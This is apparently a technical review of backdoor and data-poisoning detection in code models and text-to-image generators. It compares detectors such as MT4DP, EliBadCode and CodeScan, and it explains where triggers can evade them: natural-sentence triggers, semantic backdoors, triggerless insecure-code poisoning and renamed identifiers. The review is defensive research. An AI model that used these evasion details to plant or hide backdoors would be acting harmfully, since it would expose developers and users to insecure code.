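One clean model would not be enough. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) sets its detector's threshold at the highest score from a set of clean models. The detector raised no false alarms until the researchers tested it on clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes removed these false alarms. MT4DP's scores could depend on training in a similar way, so the clean models should differ in their learning rates and random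 starting points. If the threshold is the highest clean score, much as BDetCLIP uses the lowest, a false positive rate of 5% requires 19 clean models.

Such controls can reveal a high error rate even in a cautious detector. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports 12 false alarms on 48 clean classifiers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, suggests that false alarms can occur because clean models can have natural weaknesses that look like backdoors to a detector. It hypothesises that models with more of these weaknesses produce more false positives.

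The experiment should also report recall at every false positive rate, or at least at 1% and 5%. MT4DP's published scores describe a single threshold, and a stricter one might remove most of the false alarms while keeping many of the correct ones. A curve would show whether any threshold brings the false positive rate near 0.6%, the level needed for half the alarms to be correct when 1% of the data is poisoned. It would also allow a fair comparison between detectors that flag different numbers of queries.

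Finally, tests should vary the amount of poisoned training data, because heavy poisoning can make a detector look better than it is. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) gives the example of UNICORN, a detector for image classifiers. Its developers reported 95% accuracy when 5% of the training data was poisoned. But when only 0.1% was poisoned, its accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing on a set where half the models were clean.

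*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows what such a test could look like. It applied a behavioural detector to six small language-model add-ons trained with 0, 5, 15, 20, 25 or 50 poisoned examples. The highest attack rate the detector measured was 0.02 for both the clean add-on and the one with five poisoned examples, in which no working backdoor had formed. The rate rose to 0.28 with 15 examples, 0.53 with 20, and 1.00 with 25 or 50.

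The equivalent test for MT4DP would be to poison a growing share of the "file" pairs and count the alarms for each word at every step. If "file" already had the most alarms in the clean models and its count barely rose, its lead in the published results would not be evidence of poisoning. If its count started close to those of the other words and rose as the backdoor grew stronger, counting alarms by word would be a usable way to detect poisoning, even if most individual alarms were false.

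## Which triggers each method can miss

Every detector looks for a particular sign of poisoning. An attack that doesn't produce this sign can get past the detector and leave the backdoor working.

| Approach | Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Poisoned and clean examples separate in the model's vectors | The poisoned functions all handle files, so their vectors lie close together anyway |
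| Naturalness-based | The trigger looks out of place | The trigger is a `while` loop where most programmers write a `for` loop |
| Content-changing test | The trigger keeps working when the rest of the input changes | The trigger works only on pictures of certain classes |
| Meaning-preserving test | The tester disturbs the trigger or target word and keeps the meaning | The tester replaces "file", but the target word is "URI" |

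Behavioural tests rely on the safest assumption, that every successful attack has to change the output. But a meaning-preserving test also depends on what the tester chooses to change, and MT4DP selects this by counting words.

### Whether target words must be common

Chen and colleagues argue that attackers need frequent target words because a rare word would seldom activate the backdoor and would provide few training pairs to poison. Neither reason justifies stopping after ten words.

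The last three words on MT4DP's list, "string", "value" and "function", each occur between 20,500 and 21,600 times. The counts fall slowly here, so the eleventh word is probably almost as common. An attack may also need far fewer examples. In the tests of KillBadCode, about 2,500 poisoned pairs, roughly an eighth of the number of times "function" occurs, gave triggered snippets an average normalized rank of 5%. An earlier test of BadCode found a much weaker attack at a similar poisoning rate, so the minimum number of examples is uncertain, but it could be well below MT4DP's cut-off.

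The argument also treats every activation as equally valuable. A rare word could be more useful to an attacker than a common one if it leads to code that protects something important. Sun and colleagues let the attacker choose a target word instead of taking one from the list of frequent words, and "URI", from their web-address example, could be such a word.

A defender could add security-related words to the list, but alarm counts are less reliable for words that appear in few queries. Suppose MT4DP flags 57% of queries containing the target word and 27% of others, as in one of its tests on CodeBERT. With 100 queries per word, the expected counts are 57 and 27, and chance typically shifts each by about five. With ten queries per word, the expected counts are 5.7 and 2.7, and chance typically shifts each by about 1.5, so the two are much harder to tell apart. The defender can write more queries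 containing the rare words, since the test doesn't require knowing the right results.

### Phrases and synonyms

MT4DP can also miss a target phrase. If the phrase contains one of the ten suspected words, replacing that word breaks the phrase and should disable the backdoor. But most queries with the suspected word don't contain the phrase. If five of the 100 "file" queries did, and the backdoor raised their chance of an alarm from 27% to 57%, it would add only 1.5 alarms. If the phrase contains no suspected word, MT4DP never tests it.

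MT4DP can also miss a backdoor if the synonym shares the target word's planted association. It scores each snippet by multiplying the rank change from substituting the synonym by the rank change from masking the word, so a snippet that keeps its rank for the synonym scores zero even if masking moves it 40 places.

Taking the larger of the two changes would solve this problem, but it would also let through accidental changes that multiplying them suppresses. MT4DP also did much worse when it relied on either replacement alone.

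### Natural sentences as triggers

Experiments on image generators directly test whether detectors catch triggers that read as normal language. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors on five attacks against Stable Diffusion v1.4, with a trigger in half of the prompts. The hardest attack to detect, IBA, uses a sentence's grammatical structure as its trigger, so no single word looks odd. The table gives the AUROC of five of the detectors.

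| Detector | BadT2I | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield-CDA | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.450 | 0.055 |
| NaviT2I | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.708 | 0.549 |
| DAA-S | 0.973 | 0.960 | 0.820 | 0.766 | 0.783 |
| UFID | 0.287 | 0.374 | 0.999 | 0.490 | 0.137 |
| SET | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.929 |

T2IShield and DAA-S look for unusual patterns in cross-attention, the step where the generator uses the words of the prompt. NaviT2I masks words and measures how the model's internal activity changes. All three work well on the obvious triggers of the first three attacks and less well on IBA. UFID, which adds random phrases to the prompt and compares the resulting images, also fails on IBA. It does worse than guessing on BadT2I and Rickrolling too, so IBA's natural sentences can't be the only reason it fails.

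The attacks also differ in how they install the backdoor. Of the five, only BadT2I works through data poisoning. IBA alters the text encoder and EvilEdit edits the model's weights, so their attackers need control of the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the natural trigger and how much from the installation method.

T2IShield-CDA's score of 0.055 means it nearly always ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing its ranking would give 0.945, slightly better than SET, the detector that Li and colleagues propose. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell when to reverse the ranking. SET avoids this problem by flagging responses that are unusual in either direction.

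SET changes the strength of the model's attention instead of the prompt. Let *S* be the scores that match parts of the image with words, and *V* the information that each word contributes. SET multiplies the scores by a factor λ and measures how much the response changes:

$$R_\lambda = \mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V, \qquad D(\lambda) = \mathrm{MSE}(R_\lambda, R_1)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference. A factor λ below 1 spreads attention more evenly, and a λ above 1 concentrates it on the best-matching words. For example, if a made-up prompt has two words that contribute 1 and 0, and their scores are 2 and 0, the response is 0.88. A λ of 0.2 lowers the response to 0.60, so *D* is 0.080, and a λ of 7 raises it to 1.00, so *D* is 0.014. If the scores are 0.2 and 0 instead, attention starts out more even, and *D* is 0.002 for a λ of 0.2 and 0.064 for a λ of 7. SET learns the normal pattern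 of these changes from 1,000 clean prompts and flags prompts whose changes are far from that pattern.

Li and colleagues prove that the average responses of clean and triggered prompts separate when λ is close to 1 if the two groups differ in sensitivity. They don't prove that the groups differ, and they use values of λ from 0.2 to 20, so the evidence for SET is mainly experimental.

SET's scores separate IBA's triggered prompts from clean ones well, with an AUROC of 0.929, but its accuracy on them is only 64.9%. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would allow an accuracy of about 85%, so the threshold that SET learns from clean prompts is probably in the wrong place. SET is also sensitive to its settings. Its average AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.445 when it used 1,200 clean prompts instead of 1,000, and to 0.420 when it examined three steps of image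 generation instead of five. A defender without examples of the trigger would have trouble finding settings that work.

### Semantic backdoors

IBA's trigger is a pattern that many sentences share. In a semantic backdoor, the attacker instead makes a whole category of natural inputs produce the target output. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier whose creator has added pictures of fruit and vegetables to the class "horse". The model then labels pictures of fruit as horses, even if the pictures share no mark.

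This model can pass both kinds of behavioural test. It still labels an apple "horse" when the background changes, and it switches to "dog" when a dog replaces the apple. A clean model's label would also stay the same after the first change and switch after the second. The poisoned model's output still follows the meaning of the input, but the attacker has added apples to the "horse" class.

Berta and colleagues compare whole models. In their setup, a tester hires a company to train a model and knows the clean data and the training settings. The tester trains 14 clean models and 14 with semantic backdoors, then measures how much the company's model differs from the clean ones in its outputs on a set of images. The backdoored models help set the detection threshold. They report results as Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector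 scores 1.

For ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the comparison scored 0.86, SCALE-UP scored 0.43, and K-Arm, which searches for a small trigger, scored 0.36. Two other detectors scored at most 0.07. SCALE-UP normally checks images as they arrive, but here it had no backdoor images to check, so its score doesn't show whether it would detect a picture of fruit.

The comparison reached a J of 1.00 when the tester requested adversarial training, which makes a model resist small changes to its inputs, but with only 28 models the true J could still be about 0.80. The best version scored 0.72 in a harder test, where most of the backdoored models came from a simulated company that knew the method and tried to evade it.

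This approach assumes nothing about the trigger, but it does assume that the company otherwise followed the agreed training procedure. Berta and colleagues note that it could also flag a company that cut costs by training for too short a time.

In code search, a semantic backdoor might activate on any query about a topic, such as reading data from a disk, regardless of wording. Both "read a file into a string" and "read a document into a string" would activate it, so MT4DP would detect little change. Nobody appears to have tested MT4DP against such a backdoor.

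### Poisoning without a trigger

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) examines attacks without triggers on models that write Python code from a description. The attacker leaves the description unchanged but replaces a secure function with an insecure one that does the same job, so the model learns to write insecure code for similar requests. A behavioural test can miss this attack because there is no trigger to disrupt, and a reworded request should still produce the same insecure code.

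Improta tested spectral signatures, activation clustering and Semgrep, a program that checks code against rules for known vulnerabilities. The table gives F1 scores, and those for spectral signatures come from CodeT5+, the model on which that method did best.

| Share of data poisoned | Flagging everything | Spectral signatures | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
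| 15% | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

At the highest poisoning rate, the spectral signatures method did barely better than flagging every example. Activation clustering's best score was 0.40. On clean data, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 99% depending on the model and settings, so at worst it would have discarded 61% of the clean examples.

Semgrep did best because the insecure code is in the training data, where a scan can find it. An attacker targeting code search can keep the bait out of that data, so the same scan could miss the attack entirely. Even when the insecure code is in the data, Semgrep found only 35 of the 60 poisoned examples at a poisoning rate of 5%, and it wrongly flagged 80 clean ones.

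Improta used a small dataset and did not test behavioural methods. Comparing the output with the request, as BlackMirror does for images, might miss insecure code. A programmer who asks for a login function rarely says it should be secure, so the test would need its own standard of security.

### Planted triggers and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no method can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without some assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in a training set and kept the correct labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to other pictures. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary classifier label it "tennis ball", a backdoor that nobody had planted.

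These examples show that detection is ill-defined until someone specifies what separates a backdoor from any other feature, but they don't prove mathematically that detection is impossible. The argument applies to behavioural tests too. Removing the tennis ball changes the label in a clean model, so a test can correctly find that the output depends on the ball and still wrongly conclude that the data was poisoned.

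Some defences don't rely on a description of the trigger. They combine many models to guarantee that a prediction won't change if an attacker alters up to a certain number of training examples. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that the models must then predict well from common features alone, but real datasets contain many useful features that appear in only a few examples. The guarantee can therefore cover only a small number of poisoned examples if the models are to stay accurate.

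Code models also have natural backdoors. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen and colleagues looked for them in 44 combinations of model, task and target output, and found that they were widespread. These natural backdoors were weaker than planted ones, but the vectors of code with natural triggers were harder to separate from those of clean code.

Chen and colleagues also found that natural backdoors can carry over between models fine-tuned on the same data. This suggests that a defender could tell them from planted ones by comparing the suspect model with a clean model trained on similar data. The clean model should share many of the natural backdoors, so a dependence that appears only in the suspect model is better evidence of poisoning. However, the defender needs a dataset without poison to train the clean model.

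### What cryptography can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable, but the proof assumes a more powerful attacker, who trains the model and hands it over.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first shows that an attacker can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any classifier. The backdoor responds only to inputs prepared with a secret key. Someone without the key can't feasibly find a single input on which the original and backdoored models' outputs differ, even if they can query both. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures.

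The second result is stronger but covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with one hidden layer of random units. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Even a tester who has the full model and the training data can't feasibly tell whether the model has a backdoor. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, which include lattice problems for the first kind of model.

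Both results apply to behavioural tests that run before anyone uses the backdoor, when the tester has to choose the inputs. They don't rule out a test that checks each input as it arrives, because the attacker must eventually submit one that activates the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a related defence that adds random noise to each input. This defence can neutralise the backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes can be, but an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

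These proofs do not cover data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would probably leave detectable traces, citing the success of spectral signatures. That reason is weaker for code search, where spectral signatures did no better than chance.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a backdoor can't have cryptographic protection if the model learns the backdoor's rule only from the labels of the training data. The attacker's training procedure has to learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails as well.

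Kaneko tested this on language models using lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, Qwen2.5-7B learned the backdoor and a defender's model recovered the rule, both with 91% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions with secret weights, the accuracies were 51% and 48%, respectively, no better than guessing.

Recovering a backdoor's rule is a different task from detecting the backdoor, and the defender must first obtain examples that activate it, which can be hard. In Kaneko's results on backdoors that need several words or strings at once, an existing search method run on the backdoored model produced good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight strings. With ten, recovery usually failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The proof also doesn't apply directly to code search, where the attacker changes the snippets and leaves the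 descriptions correct.

### How often a backdoor has to work

Defenders can reply that a backdoor must change the model's behaviour often enough to be useful, which gives them something to detect. Khaddaj and colleagues base a detector on this idea. For a feature φ, let *g*<sub>φ</sub>(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with that feature when *k* such examples are in the training data. A higher output means that the model assigns the training label more confidently. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more example:

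$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

One detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset and removes the examples that contain it. The reasoning is that if a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could exploit it without poisoning any data. But clean data also has a strongest feature, so the detector needs a way to determine whether any examples are poisoned.

The defenders' reply must also distinguish how reliably a backdoor works from how often it is active. Kou and colleagues' proof for screen-operating agents shows that a reliable backdoor is easier to expose when the trigger is present, but the trigger can be extremely rare. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a company that trains a bank's loan classifier and secretly sells altered applications that the classifier always approves. The company can profit from a few customers, and the bank may never see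 an altered application in its tests.

An attacker of code search has less control, because the backdoor has to respond to queries that strangers type. MT4DP's claim about frequent words is sound on this point. It supports testing words from real searches, including less common ones that lead to sensitive code, but not a list of the ten most common words in function descriptions. Even a complete list of words would miss a backdoor triggered by a whole topic, which could change results often while giving the same ranking for every rewording of a query.

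## Access, cost and tracing an alarm back to training data

After MT4DP flags a query, a developer still has to decide what to fix. To remove the poisoned examples and retrain the model, the developer must know which examples are poisoned, and a flagged query doesn't identify any of them. Repairing the model directly requires its weights. Someone who rents access to a model has neither the training data nor the weights, and may only be able to stop using it.

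### From a flagged query to a trigger

Chen and colleagues take MT4DP's result further by counting alarms by word to find the likely target word, "file" in their example. They then collect the search results for queries containing that word and look for code that the results share. Their suspects are the three most common code sequences for dead code and altered constants, and the three most common names for BadCode, which renames functions and variables.

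The second step is another behavioural test, this time on the code. The team deletes a suspected trigger from the snippets, scores the snippets against the original query again, and measures how much the ranking changes. Deleting the real trigger should stop the snippets from matching "file".

| Trigger | What the team counted | Position of the real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code | Shared sequences | First |
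| Altered constants | Shared sequences | Second |
| Renamed identifiers | Names | Below 50th |

The evidence for the deletion test is limited. Chen and colleagues report that deleting the real trigger raised the score above the threshold, but they don't report the effect of deleting a harmless suspected sequence. The method depends on these two deletions affecting the score differently for altered constants, where a harmless sequence came first.

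The threshold is also unclear. Deleting a trigger changes the similarity of only the snippets that contain it, and MT4DP gives a score of zero to any snippet whose similarity doesn't change. If the team rescaled the scores as before, each changed snippet could add at most 0.02 to a query's average, so a list would need at least five changed snippets to reach the threshold of 0.09 in the worked case.

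The trigger's rank in these counts also depends on how many snippets contain it. The team inserted it into one result for each of the 100 "file" queries. A real attacker might publish only a few snippets with the trigger, and a sequence found in three results out of thousands would not stand out.

### Why renamed identifiers stay hidden

Chen and colleagues explain that ordinary code repeats many names, so the trigger's count doesn't stand out. Only 5.8% of the snippets in their test contained the trigger, and any name that occurs more often ranks above it. Fewer candidates outrank a dead-code trigger, because few unrelated functions share a whole statement.

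BadCode also spreads its trigger over many names. If it adds "rb" to "read_config" and "load_image", they become "read_config_rb" and "load_image_rb", which count as different names. Splitting names into fragments would reveal the repetition, but "rb" would have to be distinguished from common fragments such as "get", which appears in most Python functions.

It might be better to compare a fragment's frequency in the "file" results with its frequency in clean code. This would move "rb" up the list, but also "path", which belongs in code that handles files. The deletion test would then have to distinguish the two, but deleting "path" also removes meaning.

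### What the defender can delete

Chen and colleagues identify the target word and the trigger but do not return to the training data. If the trigger is fixed dead code, a defender can simply search the training functions for it, delete the pairs that contain it, and retrain. Grammatical dead code varies from one function to the next, so a search for one exact version would miss many of the poisoned pairs.

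If the trigger stays hidden, the defender can filter only by the target word. Deleting every pair with "file" in its description would remove about 6% of the corpus, including all the poison. If the attacker had poisoned 2,500 of 25,000 such pairs, nine in ten of the deleted pairs would be clean. The new model would also have no descriptions from which to learn what "file" means. A defender who picked the wrong word would lose a similar amount of data and keep the backdoor.

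KillBadCode avoids this problem because it works on the training samples themselves.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, start from the model's weights. Their method, EliBadCode, searches for a string that has the same effect as the trigger, then trains the model to ignore it. For a classifier *f*, a set *S* of clean code samples and a possible target output *y*, it looks for the string

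$$t_y = \arg\min_t \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} L\big(f(s \oplus t),\, y\big)$$

where *s* ⊕ *t* is the sample with *t* inserted as a name, and *L* is the model's loss. A backdoor makes its target output much easier to reach than the others, so an unusually low loss for one output raises the alarm. The method has five steps:

1. Keep only the tokens that can form a legal name. For Java, this reduces CodeBERT's vocabulary from 50,265 tokens to 15,838, and the number of possible five-token strings by a factor of about 320.
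2. In each clean sample, mask every name in turn and choose the one whose masking changes the loss least.
3. Put five random tokens there. Use the model's gradients to list 64 promising replacements for each token, try 64 random single replacements, keep the best, and repeat up to 100 times.
4. Remove each token of the resulting string in turn, and discard those that hardly affect the loss.
5. Insert the string into clean samples with correct labels, and fine-tune the model's last layer on them.

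The second step helps separate triggers from ordinary weaknesses. When the model relies heavily on a name, many odd strings placed in it can change the prediction even without a backdoor, whereas a trigger works in any name. In one example, the trigger "testo_init" changed the prediction in every position, while another string did so in only a few. The search took 25 rounds instead of 52 when it used names the model relies on less.

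EliBadCode lowered BadCode's average success rate on defect detection from 99.76% to 2.64%. Accuracy fell by 0.01% according to the abstract, but by about 1.2 percentage points in the detailed results.

For code search, EliBadCode looks for the target word and the trigger together, and the repair is less complete. The table gives the average normalized rank of triggered snippets over three models, where a higher value means a better defence. The snippets started at about 50%.

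| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | ONION | EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner (replaces the function name) | 9.6% | 15.5% | 20.1% | 25.0% |
| BadCode | 10.0% | 15.8% | 20.6% | 25.2% |

EliBadCode brought the snippets less than halfway back to where they started, and fine-tuning on clean data alone accounted for over a third of that gain. In separate tests of KillBadCode, which used a lower poisoning rate, deleting the poisoned samples and retraining moved triggered snippets back to 55%. Retraining is therefore preferable to repair for a defender who has the data.

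The reconstructed string is also of little use for finding the poisoned data. Turning it into the ten-character "testo_init" took five or six single-character edits. A string that close can suppress the backdoor, but searching the training data for it might turn up nothing.

Sun and colleagues report no false alarms on six clean models, but six are too few to rule out a true false positive rate as high as 39%. The search needs about 30 clean samples, and the repair used clean data equal to a tenth of the training set. The two steps together took 43 to 62 minutes for the code search task.

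EliBadCode assumes that the trigger is part of a name, so it covers the attack on which MT4DP's trigger recovery failed. It is not designed to reconstruct dead-code triggers, which MT4DP recovered well.

### Scanning a model through its output

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a method that tests code-writing models using only their output. CodeScan relies on the tendency of a poisoned language model, when given the first token of the attacker's code, to often produce the rest without the trigger.

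The defender chooses a type of vulnerability and supplies 20 ordinary programs, each cut off just before the security-sensitive line. For each token in a vocabulary, CodeScan adds that token to the end of all 20 programs and collects the completions. It replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders, then groups the completions line by line by structure. It uses entropy to measure how evenly the completions are spread over the groups, as STRIP does for class probabilities.

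CodeScan keeps the largest group of completions if it has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next largest. Otherwise, it checks the entropy of the groups. If the entropy exceeds 85% of its maximum, CodeScan stops following that line of completions. If not, it keeps the two largest groups. For example, given groups of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1, it would keep the group of 12. Groups of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 have an entropy of 2.30 out of a possible 2.32, which indicates no common pattern, so CodeScan would stop there.

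Clean models can also produce consistent completions, so consistency is not enough to show poisoning. After the token "month", for example, a clean model may list the months in nearly the same way every time. CodeScan therefore uses GPT-5 mini to check whether the code that the completions share contains the chosen vulnerability. BAIT, an older scanner that relies on consistency alone, flagged every clean model in the tests for two of the three vulnerabilities.

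Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with about seven billion parameters each. It flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the right vulnerable code from 81 of them. It also flagged two clean models, a false positive rate of 7.4%. Many of the poisoned models had no trigger, so a test that works by removing the trigger would miss them.

One of the vulnerabilities was code that accepts connections on every network interface. Clean models often write such code too, so the team lowered the false positive rate by telling GPT-5 mini to ignore the most common form of this code. CodeScan detects a tendency to write vulnerable code, which a model can also learn from ordinary programs.

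CodeScan stops at the first vulnerable pattern it finds, and its scans of poisoned models took 58 minutes on average. A clean model takes longer because the scan continues until it reaches the end of the vocabulary or the team's six-hour limit. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a full scan needs a million completions for each vulnerability.

CodeScan recovers the bait, but not the trigger or the training examples. In code generation, the bait is in the training data, so someone with that data could search for it, but in code search, the bait may be only in the collection that the model searches.

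A developer could therefore check that collection for vulnerable code. Yan and colleagues tested language models on 300 vulnerable samples disguised to evade earlier detectors. GPT-4 recognised 36% of one half and 12% of the other without being told what to look for, while GPT-5 mini recognised about 95% of both. Their scans cost roughly $0.0001 per call, so checking 250,000 functions of similar length would cost about $25. But every sample was vulnerable, so the test could not measure the false positive rate.

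### What each method requires

Sun and colleagues classify spectral signatures and activation clustering as defences that work before training, but both need a model already trained on the suspect data.

| Method | Access needed | When it runs | What it flags | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Training data and a model's internal vectors | After a first round of training | Training examples | Over 7.5 hours on code search data |
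| KillBadCode | Training data and some clean code | Before training | Tokens and training examples | 43 minutes on the same data |
| MT4DP | Queries and similarity scores | After training | Queries, then a target word | Two more query encodings per query |
| STRIP | Inputs, output probabilities and clean images | While the model is in use | Inputs | 10 to 100 more model runs per image |
| BlackMirror | Prompts and images | While the model is in use | Prompts and suspicious content | Five more images per prompt |
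| EliBadCode | Weights and clean samples | After training | Models, with an approximate trigger | 43 to 62 minutes for code search |
| CodeScan | Prompts and generated code | After training | Models, with the vulnerable code | Up to six hours per vulnerability |

MT4DP needs somewhat more access than just sending queries, because it has to score the same 50 snippets against each changed query. A public search service might return only its new top results, leaving out some of the original 50.

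### Counting the operations

For one query, MT4DP encodes three versions of the text and searches the collection once, which the user's request requires anyway. It then calculates 100 new similarities, 50 for each follow-up query. The snippets' vectors don't change, so the model doesn't have to re-encode any code. Choosing the synonyms adds about 210 encodings in total, for the ten suspected words and 20 candidates for each.

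STRIP runs the model on the original image and, in the main tests, on 100 blends. Gao and colleagues found that ten blends were enough for one trigger on traffic signs. Creating and classifying those ten added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 needed for the original image, more than doubling the total time.

BlackMirror needs much more computation for each input. It generates five images in addition to the original, and a vision-language model lists the objects in the original several times. Li and colleagues report an average of 3.14 checks per prompt, one for each suspicious object, but their formulas score every object in all five new images, which would mean about 16 separate questions. UFID compares every pair of images, but five images make only ten pairs, and comparing two vectors takes far less computation than asking a model with seven billion parameters about a picture. Li and colleagues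 nevertheless argue that their checks take less computation than UFID's comparisons.

A spectral scan runs the model once on each training example, finds the top *k* directions, and calculates one score per example. Scanning the 251,820 examples in KillBadCode's code search test takes as many model runs as STRIP needs for about 2,500 images. The defender scans only once, but has to train the model before the scan and again after removing the suspected examples.

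### An order for combining the methods

The order below is an untested judgement about code search. It leaves out spectral signatures and activation clustering because they are slow and did no better than chance on this task.

1. Scan the training data with KillBadCode, and have a person check the suspected tokens before deleting anything. This is the cheapest way to get a list of training examples.
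2. Check the collection that the model will search for vulnerable code, since the attack does little harm without the bait.
3. After training, run MT4DP on words from real searches, and run the same queries through clean models for comparison.
4. If one word has far more alarms than in the clean models, look for shared code in its results. If none stands out, use EliBadCode to look for a trigger in the names.
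5. Search the training data for the trigger, including partial matches, then delete the affected pairs and retrain.

Someone who has the weights but not the training data can start at the second step and finish with EliBadCode's repair. Filtering incoming code could add protection. When Sun and colleagues removed input tokens whose vectors closely matched the reconstructed trigger, the success rates of two attacks fell to zero without any change to the model.
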